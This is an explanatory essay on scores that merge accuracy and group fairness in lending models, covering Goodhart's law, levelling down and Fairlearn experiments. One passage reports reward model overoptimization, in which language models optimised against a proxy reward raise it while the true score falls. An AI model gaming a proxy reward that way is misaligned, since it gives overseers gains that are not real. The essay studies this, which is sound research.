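# Combining fairness and accuracy in a single score: how it fails and how to test it

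## Accuracy, group fairness and the combined score

A combined score is a single number that merges how often a machine-learning model is right with how evenly it treats different groups of people. Developers can compute one for any model that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. The score is an attempt to judge a model on both measures, because a highly accurate model can still make most of its mistakes on one group, and a model that treats all groups perfectly evenly can still be useless.

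Regulation has pushed more firms to measure fairness. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) cite New York City's rules on bias audits of automated hiring tools and the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how a high-risk system performs for the groups it is meant for. They note that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness, and that attempts to define fairness universally have failed because it depends so much on context. A developer who has to report on fairness must therefore first decide what to measure.

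### Counting a model's decisions

In an example with invented numbers, a lender's model decides on 1,000 applications. Group A has 800 applicants, of whom 400 are qualified, meaning they would repay. Group B has 200, of whom 100 are qualified. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) use a similar lending case in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* and explain that a loan benefits an applicant who can repay it on time and harms one who will default.

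Each decision the model makes is one of four types. Accepting a qualified applicant is a true positive (TP), and rejecting one is a false negative (FN). Accepting an unqualified applicant is a false positive (FP), and rejecting one is a true negative (TN). All the usual rates are ratios computed from the counts of these four types.

Suppose the lender's existing model, the baseline, accepts 360 of the 400 qualified applicants in group A and 70 of the 100 in group B, and rejects 90% of the unqualified applicants in each group. It then has the following rates.

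| Quantity | Formula | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Acceptance rate | (TP + FP) / all | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The base rate, which the online notes *Parity Measures* list as prevalence, is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. It describes the applicants, not the model. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model accepts. Overall accuracy is an average over people, so larger groups count for more. The baseline's overall accuracy of 0.88 is much closer to group A's 0.90 than to group B's 0.80 because group A makes up four-fifths of the applicants.

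### Three definitions of group fairness

Group fairness compares rates like these between groups. Y = 1 means that an applicant is qualified, Ŷ = 1 means that the applicant is accepted, and G is the applicant's group. Three common definitions of group fairness differ in which applicants they compare.

Demographic parity compares everybody. It requires equal acceptance rates, whatever the true outcomes:

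Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The baseline misses demographic parity by 0.10, since it accepts 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The formula doesn't include Y, so, as Weerts and colleagues point out, demographic parity rules out a model that makes no mistakes if base rates differ between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other are qualified, a lender that made no mistakes would accept applicants at those rates and violate demographic parity.

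Equal opportunity compares only the qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it for cases where one outcome is the advantageous one, and their illustration is also a loan: people who pay back should have an equal chance of getting the money in the first place. In symbols, the true positive rates must match:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

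The baseline fails here too, with 0.90 against 0.70. Equal opportunity places no requirement on how the model treats people who will default.

Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds that requirement. True positive rates must match, and so must false positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Any model that meets equalized odds therefore meets equal opportunity, but not the other way round. False positives matter most where a positive prediction does harm. Barr and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in parts of the United States to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that one kind of mistake, a high-risk label for somebody who did not go on to reoffend, was twice as common for African Americans as for white people. Several later papers disputed the claim that COMPAS was biased.

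In the lending case, matching the true positive rates satisfies all three definitions, because the model approves unqualified applicants at the same rate in both groups and the base rates are equal. Real data rarely meet both conditions, but because this example does, the arithmetic here can proceed without first choosing a definition.

An equality either holds or fails, and a score needs a matter of degree. The usual solution is to measure the distance from equality. For the lender, the gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' true positive rates:

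gap = |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because the criteria depend only on the true outcome, the decision and the group, not on the model's features or inner workings. For two groups, an outside auditor can compute the gap from eight counts, one for each combination of group, true outcome and decision, without examining the model. But these counts leave out much about why the model decides as it does.

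The second is that a useless model can meet them. Hardt and colleagues observe that a constant predictor, which accepts everybody or rejects everybody, trivially satisfies equalized odds. Their method therefore minimizes expected loss among the predictors that satisfy the fairness condition, using a penalty that the user assigns to each kind of mistake. A fairness measure needs a second measure beside it, which is why people combine the two in a single score.

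### Why people want one number

Choosing between two models is easy if one is more accurate and also has the smaller gap. If one is more accurate but the other has the smaller gap, somebody has to decide how much accuracy a given reduction in the gap is worth before the models can be ranked. A combined score sets that trade-off once, in a formula that applies to every model.

This is a real convenience. A team with three candidates can sit down and argue about them. A team whose software trains several hundred variants overnight cannot, and the software needs a rule for keeping one result and discarding another. A pass mark is also simpler to write for one number than for two. Something like it already exists for fairness alone: Hardt and colleagues cite a formal version of the "80% rule" from the legal literature, under which a model has a disparate impact if one group's acceptance rate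 is no more than 0.8 times the other's. (The baseline lender sits exactly on that line, at 0.40 against 0.50.)

There is also an institutional reason to use a single score. *goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay on the *Back of Mind* blog, relays the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument about school grades. A teacher may know a student's work in detail, but the grade is all that a bureaucracy can pass between contexts, average and use to make decisions. Similarly, a manager, customer or regulator who will never look at the eight counts can still compare model scores of 0.84 and 0.90.

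Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, gives the opposite advice. She recommends looking at many metrics without reducing them to one, and involving people with first-hand experience of the system. Her example is diversity at technology companies, where the hiring rate means little without promotion rates, retention rates and the accounts of the people who work there. This is good advice for a person reading a report, but it does not help the overnight search, which still has to keep one model.

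Combined scores enter the work at three points, and they exert a different amount of pressure at each. The first is training. A training procedure adjusts a model's parameters so as to lower a quantity known as the loss, and a developer can add a fairness penalty to it:

loss = prediction error + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ, and a larger λ penalizes the gap more heavily. Each training step then optimizes the combined quantity directly. Weerts and colleagues list this among the standard approaches, along with correcting the training data beforehand and adjusting the predictions afterwards.

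The second point is selection, where the developer trains several models by any method, computes each one's score on data set aside for this purpose, and keeps the model with the highest score. A search over five thousand models is far more likely than a search over five to include one that scores well for a reason nobody intended.

The third is the leaderboard, a public table that ranks models from different teams by the same score. Teams see which submissions rank high, copy what worked and try again, so the pressure to optimise the score builds up over months and across organisations rather than coming from a single procedure. Researchers have published several designs of combined score, with quite different scales and weights.

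### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. Thomas gives the example of researchers who looked for the factors in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, been tested and received the billing code for a stroke, rather than who had actually had one, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

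Both halves of a combined score are proxies in this sense. The lender presumably wants people who can repay to get loans, whichever group they belong to, but it can only compute a pair of rates from past records, and those records may be wrong. Weerts and colleagues borrow an example in which clerks are more lenient about repayment deadlines with men than with women, so more women have a late payment on file. A model can match these recorded outcomes perfectly and still reproduce the clerks' unequal treatment.

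An imperfect proxy may still be a decent guide as long as people only observe it. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when they use it to control outcomes. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, formulated the law in a paper on UK monetary policy from the Reserve Bank of Australia's July 1975 conference in Sydney. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, repeat the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

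Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, later turned Goodhart's remark into a general rule that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the rule the wording most people know in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

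Goodhart's wording is about a relationship between quantities and allows for exceptions ("will tend to"), while Strathern's is about measures in general and allows for none. Taken literally, hers is too strong, since people often improve things by optimising imperfect measures. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes recent attempts to formalise the law, which separate the cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from those where it does damage. We call the damaging cases Goodhart failures, meaning that the proxy rises under optimisation while the goal stalls or falls.

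Hennessy and Goodhart give credit scoring as one example of how Goodhart's law affects machine learning. In their model, a statistician fits a regression to unmanipulated past data and publishes the formula. Future applicants want a high prediction and can alter their own data at some cost. Other things being equal, they make the largest changes to the variables with the largest coefficients. A formula that was accurate for past applicants then gives new ones predictions that are too high, because they are responding to the lender's use of it. If the cost grows with the square of the alteration and is the same for every variable, the excess is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by the cost parameter.

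Developers put pressure on a combined score when they train and choose models to raise it, even if no applicant cheats. Weerts and colleagues argue that anyone who designs an algorithm to satisfy a fairness measure has to assume that Goodhart's law does not apply to that measure.

### Four lending models and their scores

Suppose that the lender's developers have four models to choose from and give the two terms equal weight:

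combined score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × (1 − gap)

The combined score uses accuracy and a fairness term, 1 − gap. Subtracting the gap from 1 makes higher values better for both terms.

The baseline is the model described above. The repaired model accepts ten more qualified applicants in group B and does not change the results for group A. The levelled-down model keeps the baseline results for group B and lowers the true positive rate in group A from 0.90 to 0.70. These three models all reject 90% of the unqualified applicants in each group. The approve-all model accepts all 1,000 applicants, including the 500 who would default. It is degenerate, meaning that it satisfies a metric trivially but is useless.

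| Model | Qualified accepted, A (of 400) | Qualified accepted, B (of 100) | Unqualified rejected (of 500) | Accuracy | Gap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 360 | 70 | 450 | 880 / 1,000 = 0.88 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.84 |
| Repaired | 360 | 80 | 450 | 890 / 1,000 = 0.89 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.895 |
| Levelled-down | 280 | 70 | 450 | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90 |
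| Approve-all | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 |

The levelled-down model has the highest combined score, 0.005 above the repaired model. Group B gets the same results as under the baseline, while 80 more qualified people in group A are refused a loan. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off, with no gain for the other, is called levelling down, and philosophers have long raised it as an objection to equality as a goal in itself. The levelled-down model turns away 90 more qualified applicants than the repaired model, 80 in group A and 10 in group B.

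## Why optimising a combined score breaks it

The levelled-down model beats the repaired one by only 0.005, and a slightly different formula would reverse the order. The work behind the two models differs far more than their scores do. To accept ten more qualified applicants in group B without letting in more who will default, the lender needs better data on group B. To refuse 80 more qualified applicants in group A, a developer only has to raise group A's cut-off. (A higher cut-off would also stop a few unqualified applicants, so the example slightly understates what levelling down gains. Lowering group B's cut-off would be just as quick, but it would let in more defaulters, and suppose that the lender's risk department forbids it.)

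### Buying points where they are cheapest

Accepting one more qualified person in group B raises the combined score more than refusing one in group A. The acceptance raises accuracy by 0.001 and cuts the gap by 0.01, which adds 0.0055 to the score. The refusal lowers accuracy by 0.001 and cuts the gap by 0.0025, which adds 0.00075. Ten acceptances therefore add 0.055, and 80 refusals add 0.06. A model that accepted 90 of the 100 qualified applicants in group B, and otherwise matched the baseline, would score 0.95, so the formula ranks a full repair above levelling down.

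Suppose that levelling down by changing the cut-off takes one day, and that collecting the data for the repair takes twenty. Levelling down then raises the score by 0.06 points per day of work and the repair raises it by 0.00275, about a twentieth as much. Anyone who wants a higher score quickly will change the cut-off, and so will an automated search that can adjust cut-offs but can't collect data.

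The general version is a standard piece of calculus. Suppose a team has a fixed amount of effort, E, and splits it between general accuracy (a), real fairness (r) and cosmetic fairness (c), meaning changes that shrink the measured gap without helping the worse-served group. Accuracy, A, may respond to all three kinds of effort, and the fairness term, F, to the last two. With weight w on accuracy, the team maximises

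score = w × A(a, r, c) + (1 − w) × F(r, c), subject to a + r + c = E

At the maximum, the last hour spent on each activity must earn the same number of points, since otherwise the team could gain by moving an hour from one to another:

w × ∂A/∂a = w × ∂A/∂r + (1 − w) × ∂F/∂r = w × ∂A/∂c + (1 − w) × ∂F/∂c

This holds for every activity that gets any effort. An activity gets none if even its first hour adds fewer points than an hour on the others. Levelling down reduces accuracy, so ∂A/∂c is negative, but ∂F/∂c is large enough to make up for it. The condition doesn't include the lender's actual goal, so real and cosmetic fairness differ in it only by how many points an hour of each adds.

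In the lending example, once the team has made the cosmetic gain of levelling down, a real improvement can lower the score. With both groups at 0.70, accepting ten more qualified applicants in group B opens a new gap of 0.10 and lowers the score by 0.045, from 0.90 to 0.855, unless someone raises group A's rate at the same time. The same change made from the baseline raised the score by 0.055.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in the design of pay. It models an employer whose worker has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly. Strong rewards for the well-measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. Weaker rewards draw away less, and Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good output measures exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

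Putting more weight on fairness doesn't fix a combined score, because it increases the reward for real and cosmetic changes alike. With weights of 0.7 on fairness and 0.3 on accuracy, the repaired model scores 0.073 above the baseline and the levelled-down model scores 0.116 above it. The levelled-down model's lead over the repaired one therefore grows from 0.005 to 0.043.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

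A combined score can rise without a real improvement in fairness or accuracy for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper treats one metric at a time and notes only that several metrics follow similar dynamics. The lending cases below extend its scheme.

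Regressional failure comes from noise. If the measured score is the goal plus a random error, then picking the highest score also picks for a large error. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric. In the lending example most of the noise is in the fairness term. Group B has only 100 qualified applicants, so chance typically moves its measured true positive rate by about 0.046 in either direction, while overall accuracy, an average over 1,000 people, moves by about 0.01. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the arithmetic for the simplest case, where goal and noise are independent and normally distributed:

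real share of an apparent lead = variance of the goal / (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

If the candidate models' true fairness gaps vary about as much as the noise, roughly half of any apparent lead in fairness is luck, and searching through more models increases the amount that is luck. This noise makes the real gains smaller than they look, but it never makes the goal fall as the proxy rises.

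Extremal failure happens when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop predicting damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. Among lending models that developers build in good faith, a gap of 0.10 probably means that group B fares better than it would under a gap of 0.20. That pattern can't be assumed to hold at a gap of exactly 0, because the approve-all and levelled-down models have that gap, as does a model that rejects everybody.

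In a causal failure, the people who rely on the metric act on it in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Suppose the lender notices that branches with fuller files on group B have smaller gaps. Fuller files help staff recognise more of the qualified applicants, so a small gap is a sign of good decisions. A developer then deletes incomplete files from the test data, which removes 20 of the 30 qualified group B applicants whom the baseline refused. The measured rate for group B becomes 70 of 80, or 0.875, and accuracy becomes 880 of 980, or 0.898. The combined score rises from 0.84 to 0.936, although every applicant has received the same decision as before. The developer may not have meant to cheat, as deleting incomplete records is routine.

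Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own aims. The Cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. If the lender pays its branches a bonus for a high combined score, staff can quietly discourage group B applicants with irregular incomes from applying. If 20 such people never apply, the numbers change exactly as they did when the 20 files were deleted, but an auditor who checks the data cleaning will find nothing wrong. The applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, who alter their own data to get a better prediction, are another example of adversarial failure.

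More test data reduces the regressional problem but not the other three. Levelling down remains a problem however much data there is, because the gap it produces really is 0.

### Goals that the score leaves out

The lender wants more from its model than accuracy and a small gap. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case where a proxy covers only some of the things a person values. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each one. A resource limit prevents all the attributes from rising together, and each has a minimum. A machine maximises a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes.

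Their first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy value, so the process could not have settled there. At the lender, staff can spend their hours checking files, which raises accuracy, or answering applicants promptly, which the score omits. If the optimisation runs until it settles, applicants wait as long as the lender will tolerate.

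Optimising a proxy can still be worthwhile even if it drives an omitted attribute to its minimum. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it isn't, and under which utility eventually falls below any given level. One is, loosely, that a large enough move in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the proxy includes any two of the four, total utility rises at first and later falls below its starting value.

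Levelling down is a different flaw, which the theorems don't cover because they assume that the proxy increases with every attribute it includes. The lender's combined score includes group A's true positive rate twice, once in accuracy and once in the gap, and the two effects have opposite signs. While group A is ahead, each percentage point added to its true positive rate lowers the score by 0.003, which gives the developer an incentive to reject qualified people in group A.

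One of the paper's remedies still works here. If the machine can hold the omitted attributes at their present values, and the proxy matches the person's utility when it does, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The paper acknowledges that this is hard when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. But the lender knows one of them, and holding group A's rate at 0.90 rules out the levelled-down model while still allowing the repair. The other remedy is to revise the proxy at intervals, always choosing the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the utility gained per unit of the scarce resource. The paper proves that this improves matters only close to the current state, and only for a machine that wastes nothing.

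### Thin and heavy tails

A proxy can include everything that matters and still be inexact. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the plainest case:

M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them, which is independent of G in all but one of the theorems. Optimisation means keeping only the candidates with the highest M, say the top 1%, and then looking at G among them. The failure is weak if M and G are no longer correlated among these candidates, so that more optimisation is useless, and strong if the correlation turns negative, so that more optimisation does harm.

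The tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large errors become rare, determines which of the two occurs. If a good candidate and a poor one both clear a pass mark for M, the poor one needed a larger error to do so. With normally distributed errors, a candidate that needed a very large error has usually only just cleared the mark. With exponential errors, the expected overshoot is the same however large the required error was, so among candidates that pass, a higher M carries no information about G. With power-law errors, where huge values are rare but not negligible, the expected overshoot grows with the required error. Poor candidates that pass then tend to do so by a wider margin than good ones, and the highest values of M belong to poor candidates.

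The power-law case does less damage than the word "strong" suggests. When G lies between 0 and 1, its expected value rises under optimisation, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without optimisation. To get unlimited harm, El-Mhamdi and Hoang have to drop the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal, and let the errors have heavier tails where the goal is worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence in more detail and reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. If the goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal rises without limit even as its correlation with the measure fades, a case they call benign. They also construct a case in which low values of the goal occur with large, heavy-tailed discrepancies. There the goal falls to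 its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of what the earlier work suggests.

The dependent case is closer to the lender's problem, where the levelled-down model has a large discrepancy because it treats group A badly. Combining accuracy and the gap does not cancel their errors, because they measure different parts of the lender's goal and an error in one has no counterpart in the other. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that aggregating several metrics might make a proxy more robust by reducing variance, though they leave this to future work. That is plausible when the metrics all measure the same goal.

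### Why the goal rises before it falls

Optimising a proxy usually improves the true goal for a while and then makes it worse, so the failure is harder to notice than one that starts immediately. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In problems with finitely many states and actions, each way of behaving is a point in a solid with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward each rise steadily in a fixed direction. As long as the angle between these directions is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to continue along it, where the proxy still rises but the true reward may not.

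The lending example works the same way in two dimensions. Suppose the goal is to raise the average of the two groups' true positive rates, and that even with the best data available, the model could accept at most 80 of the 100 qualified applicants in group B. Assume also that changing either rate by a percentage point takes the same effort, and that the developers always move in the direction that raises the combined score fastest.

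| Stage | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Combined score | Goal (average of the two rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.840 | 0.800 |
| Group B reaches its limit | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.911 | 0.823 |
| Gap closes | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.925 | 0.800 |

On the first stretch, group B gains more than group A loses. On the second, group B cannot gain any more, so the only way to raise the score is to refuse more people in group A. The score rises over both stretches, but the goal returns to its starting value.

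Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop optimising. The developer sets an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's, and stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the lending case, the angle is about 74 degrees and the steepest rate is 0.63, so the threshold is 0.60. The score rises at a rate of 0.63 on the first stretch and 0.30 on the second, so the developers stop at the corner between them, where the goal is highest.

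Across randomly generated grid worlds, decision trees and other small problems, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it is pessimistic and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a correct bound on θ, the angle between the score and the goal, and gives no guarantee if the developer underestimates that angle. There is no agreed way to estimate the angle for a fairness measure, so the rule is more useful as an explanation than as a procedure.

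The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model against that prediction. Gao and colleagues studied this in 2022 with models of the GPT-3 family, now several generations old. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and measure the gold score at every point.

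They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured d, the square root of a standard statistical distance (the KL divergence) between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. The gold score followed

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

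where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the best-of-n formula the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and falls from there. The team had chosen that formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested its prediction up to 60,000, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the over-optimisation.

They also tried a kind of two-part objective, the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Like early stopping, the penalty limited how far the model moved, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. They attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer ones were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

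The gold model is a stand-in for human judgement, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what the labels reward and what people want. A fairness term has this kind of difference, because measured rates can be equal across groups without people being treated fairly.

### How hard ordinary tuning pushes

Most of these theorems describe unlimited optimisation, but fairness tuning is often modest. A developer may train twenty models with different penalties on the gap and keep one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that the safety of this depends on how the errors are distributed. For a score whose correlation with the goal is 0.98, a developer could keep only the best one in about 185,000 candidates before the correlation among the survivors became a worry, if the errors are normal. If the errors follow a power law, selecting more narrowly than the top 20% may do harm. Keeping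 one model in twenty could therefore be safe or already too selective, and the developer can't tell which from the correlation alone.

A combined score also has limits that the theorems lack. Accuracy and the gap both lie between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy and the damage are bounded. At worst, levelling down means refusing every qualified applicant in both groups. Also, in four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never fell.

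None of this protects the lender, whose developers would still have picked the wrong model from a choice of four. The risk in a small search depends on whether the pool contains a model that raises the score without treating either group better. Twenty models that differ only in how much data they use on group B are probably safe to rank by the combined score. If they also differ in their cut-offs for group A, the search may well find levelling down quickly. Training against the gap is riskier still, because each of thousands of small adjustments is chosen to raise the score at that point, and lowering group A's rate is one way to do that from the baseline.

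The position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed limit on optimisation. It concerns powerful systems under strong optimisation pressure, where a mistake might be irreversible. A lender is in an easier position. It can't predict the breaking point either, but it can compare each group's true positive rate before and after every change. In the lending example, this comparison immediately reveals the levelled-down model.

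## Choosing what the fairness term measures

The lender's score goes wrong even before it combines fairness with accuracy, because the fairness term alone gives the levelled-down model 1 and the repaired model 0.90. The first design step is therefore to decide what the fairness term should measure.

Weerts and colleagues think fairness measures are especially prone to Goodhart's law because each is a simple formula for a complicated moral idea. The formula matches the idea only under certain assumptions about how an inequality arose and what people are owed. An algorithm that optimises the measure will produce equal rates across groups whether or not those assumptions hold, while a person who only monitors it can question them.

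### When equal rates are fair

Weerts and colleagues work out the assumptions by extending a framework by Hertweck and colleagues that follows a person from innate potential to actual characteristics, then to recorded data, then to the model's decision. Inequality between groups can enter at each step. Bad schooling can leave a talented person unqualified ("life's bias"). Lenient clerks can make one group's repayment records look better than they should ("measurement bias"). A model's inputs can be less informative about one group ("technical bias"). Weerts and colleagues add a last stage, the decision's benefit or harm to the person, because the same decision can help one applicant and hurt another.

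Two situations could justify demographic parity. In the first, the groups have equal innate potential but now differ because of unjust circumstances, and everyone who is accepted benefits. A job interview roughly fits this description, but a loan doesn't, because it harms people who will default. In the second, the records are biased and the true base rates are equal, but nobody can confirm this from the records themselves.

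Outside these situations, demographic parity can hurt the people it should protect. Suppose that poor access to good food has given one group a higher rate of a deadly disease. Equal diagnosis rates would then mean diagnosing fewer people in that group, and some who need preventive treatment would go without it.

Equalized odds compares decisions with recorded outcomes, so it needs accurate records. If the records are accurate, if the groups have equal base rates, and if a decision's value depends on whether it is correct, then unequal error rates come from the model, and people in the worse-served group have a fair complaint. The lending example meets these conditions as long as the lender trusts its records.

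A model can violate equalized odds while harming two groups equally. This happens if false positives and false negatives do the same damage and the model is equally accurate for both groups, but makes only false positives in one and only false negatives in the other. If base rates differ because of past injustice, enforcing equalized odds amounts to weighing mistakes differently for different groups. That choice needs a justification, which Weerts and colleagues think a developer could sometimes provide.

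### What an algorithm does with the metric

Hardt and colleagues' method takes a trained model's scores and picks a cut-off for each group. A cut-off implies a view about costs. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 do repay, the best cut-off is

t = (c(FP) − c(TN)) / (c(FP) − c(TN) + c(FN) − c(TP))

where c is the cost of each type of decision. If a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer, and correct decisions cost nothing, the cut-off should be 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the algorithm then lowers group B's cut-off to 0.6, the lender is acting as though a default in group B cost only 1.5 times as much as a lost customer. Nobody at the lender chose that number.

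A separate cut-off is sometimes exactly right. If prejudiced managers have marked down everybody in one group by about the same amount, lowering that group's cut-off by the same amount undoes the damage. But the algorithm will equalize the rates whether or not the adjustment matches the effect of the prejudice.

Separate cut-offs can't always achieve equalized odds, so the method also uses lotteries. Suppose the lender applies it to the baseline's accept-or-reject decisions and counts both kinds of mistake equally. The method can't add any information about group B, so it makes the decisions about group A worse. It randomly refuses 90 of the 400 group A applicants whom the baseline accepts, and randomly accepts 10 of the 400 whom the baseline rejects. On average, 81 of the 90 and 1 of the 10 are qualified. Group A ends up with 280 qualified and 40 unqualified acceptances and nothing changes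 for group B, so the results are the same as the levelled-down model's.

Weerts and colleagues also object to the lottery itself. Two identical applicants can get different decisions, and the lender cannot give the rejected applicant a reason. When the method has scores to work with, it draws lots only among people whose scores fall between two cut-offs. These people are not necessarily borderline cases, because a middling score may come from a badly calibrated model. Nothing limits the distance between the cut-offs either, so at the extreme a whole group gets random decisions.

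### Levelling down

A gap measure depends only on the difference between two rates. Lowering the higher rate by a point therefore reduces the gap as much as raising the lower one by a point. This holds for acceptance rates, true positive rates or any other rate, so every gap measure rewards levelling down.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why optimisers close a gap between groups partly by making the better-served group worse off. A model's predictions are uncertain for some people in every group, and changing the decisions about those people reduces accuracy only slightly. Refusing borderline people in the better-served group and accepting borderline people in the other therefore closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Closing it only by accepting more people in the worse-served group means overturning decisions based on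 more certain predictions. The paper cites a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, for a well-calibrated model, changing decisions in both groups is optimal.

To see whether this happens in practice, they ran the quick-start example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on a standard benchmark dataset. They enforced equal acceptance rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn, and let the decision trees grow to 10 levels instead of 4 so that the models could tell the groups apart. Each time, the worse-off group's rate went up and the better-off group's went down. A code sample from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit gave the same pattern. (Some of that toolkit's other samples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data.)

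These runs don't establish levelling down in the strict sense, because the worse-off group gained, and that gain might have required the other group's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same point, and add that the usual practice of reporting fairness as a single gap makes it impossible to tell whether levelling down occurred.

In a further experiment, requiring a minimum acceptance rate for each group instead of equal rates raised women's acceptance rate to match men's without lowering men's. This suggests that the men's loss was avoidable, but closing the gap this way typically reduced overall accuracy more than requiring equal rates did, and the plotted trade-offs come from training data. As an example of outright harm, the paper cites Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision improved equal opportunity by lowering every group's average true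 positive rate.

The levelling-down objection in philosophy is that if equality is good in itself, then achieving it by making some people worse off and nobody better off must be an improvement in at least one respect, which seems absurd. The objection rests on the idea that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for someone. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a hospital that lets its cancer screening system miss more cancers in white patients until the miss rate matches that for Black patients. No Black patient gets treated any sooner as a result.

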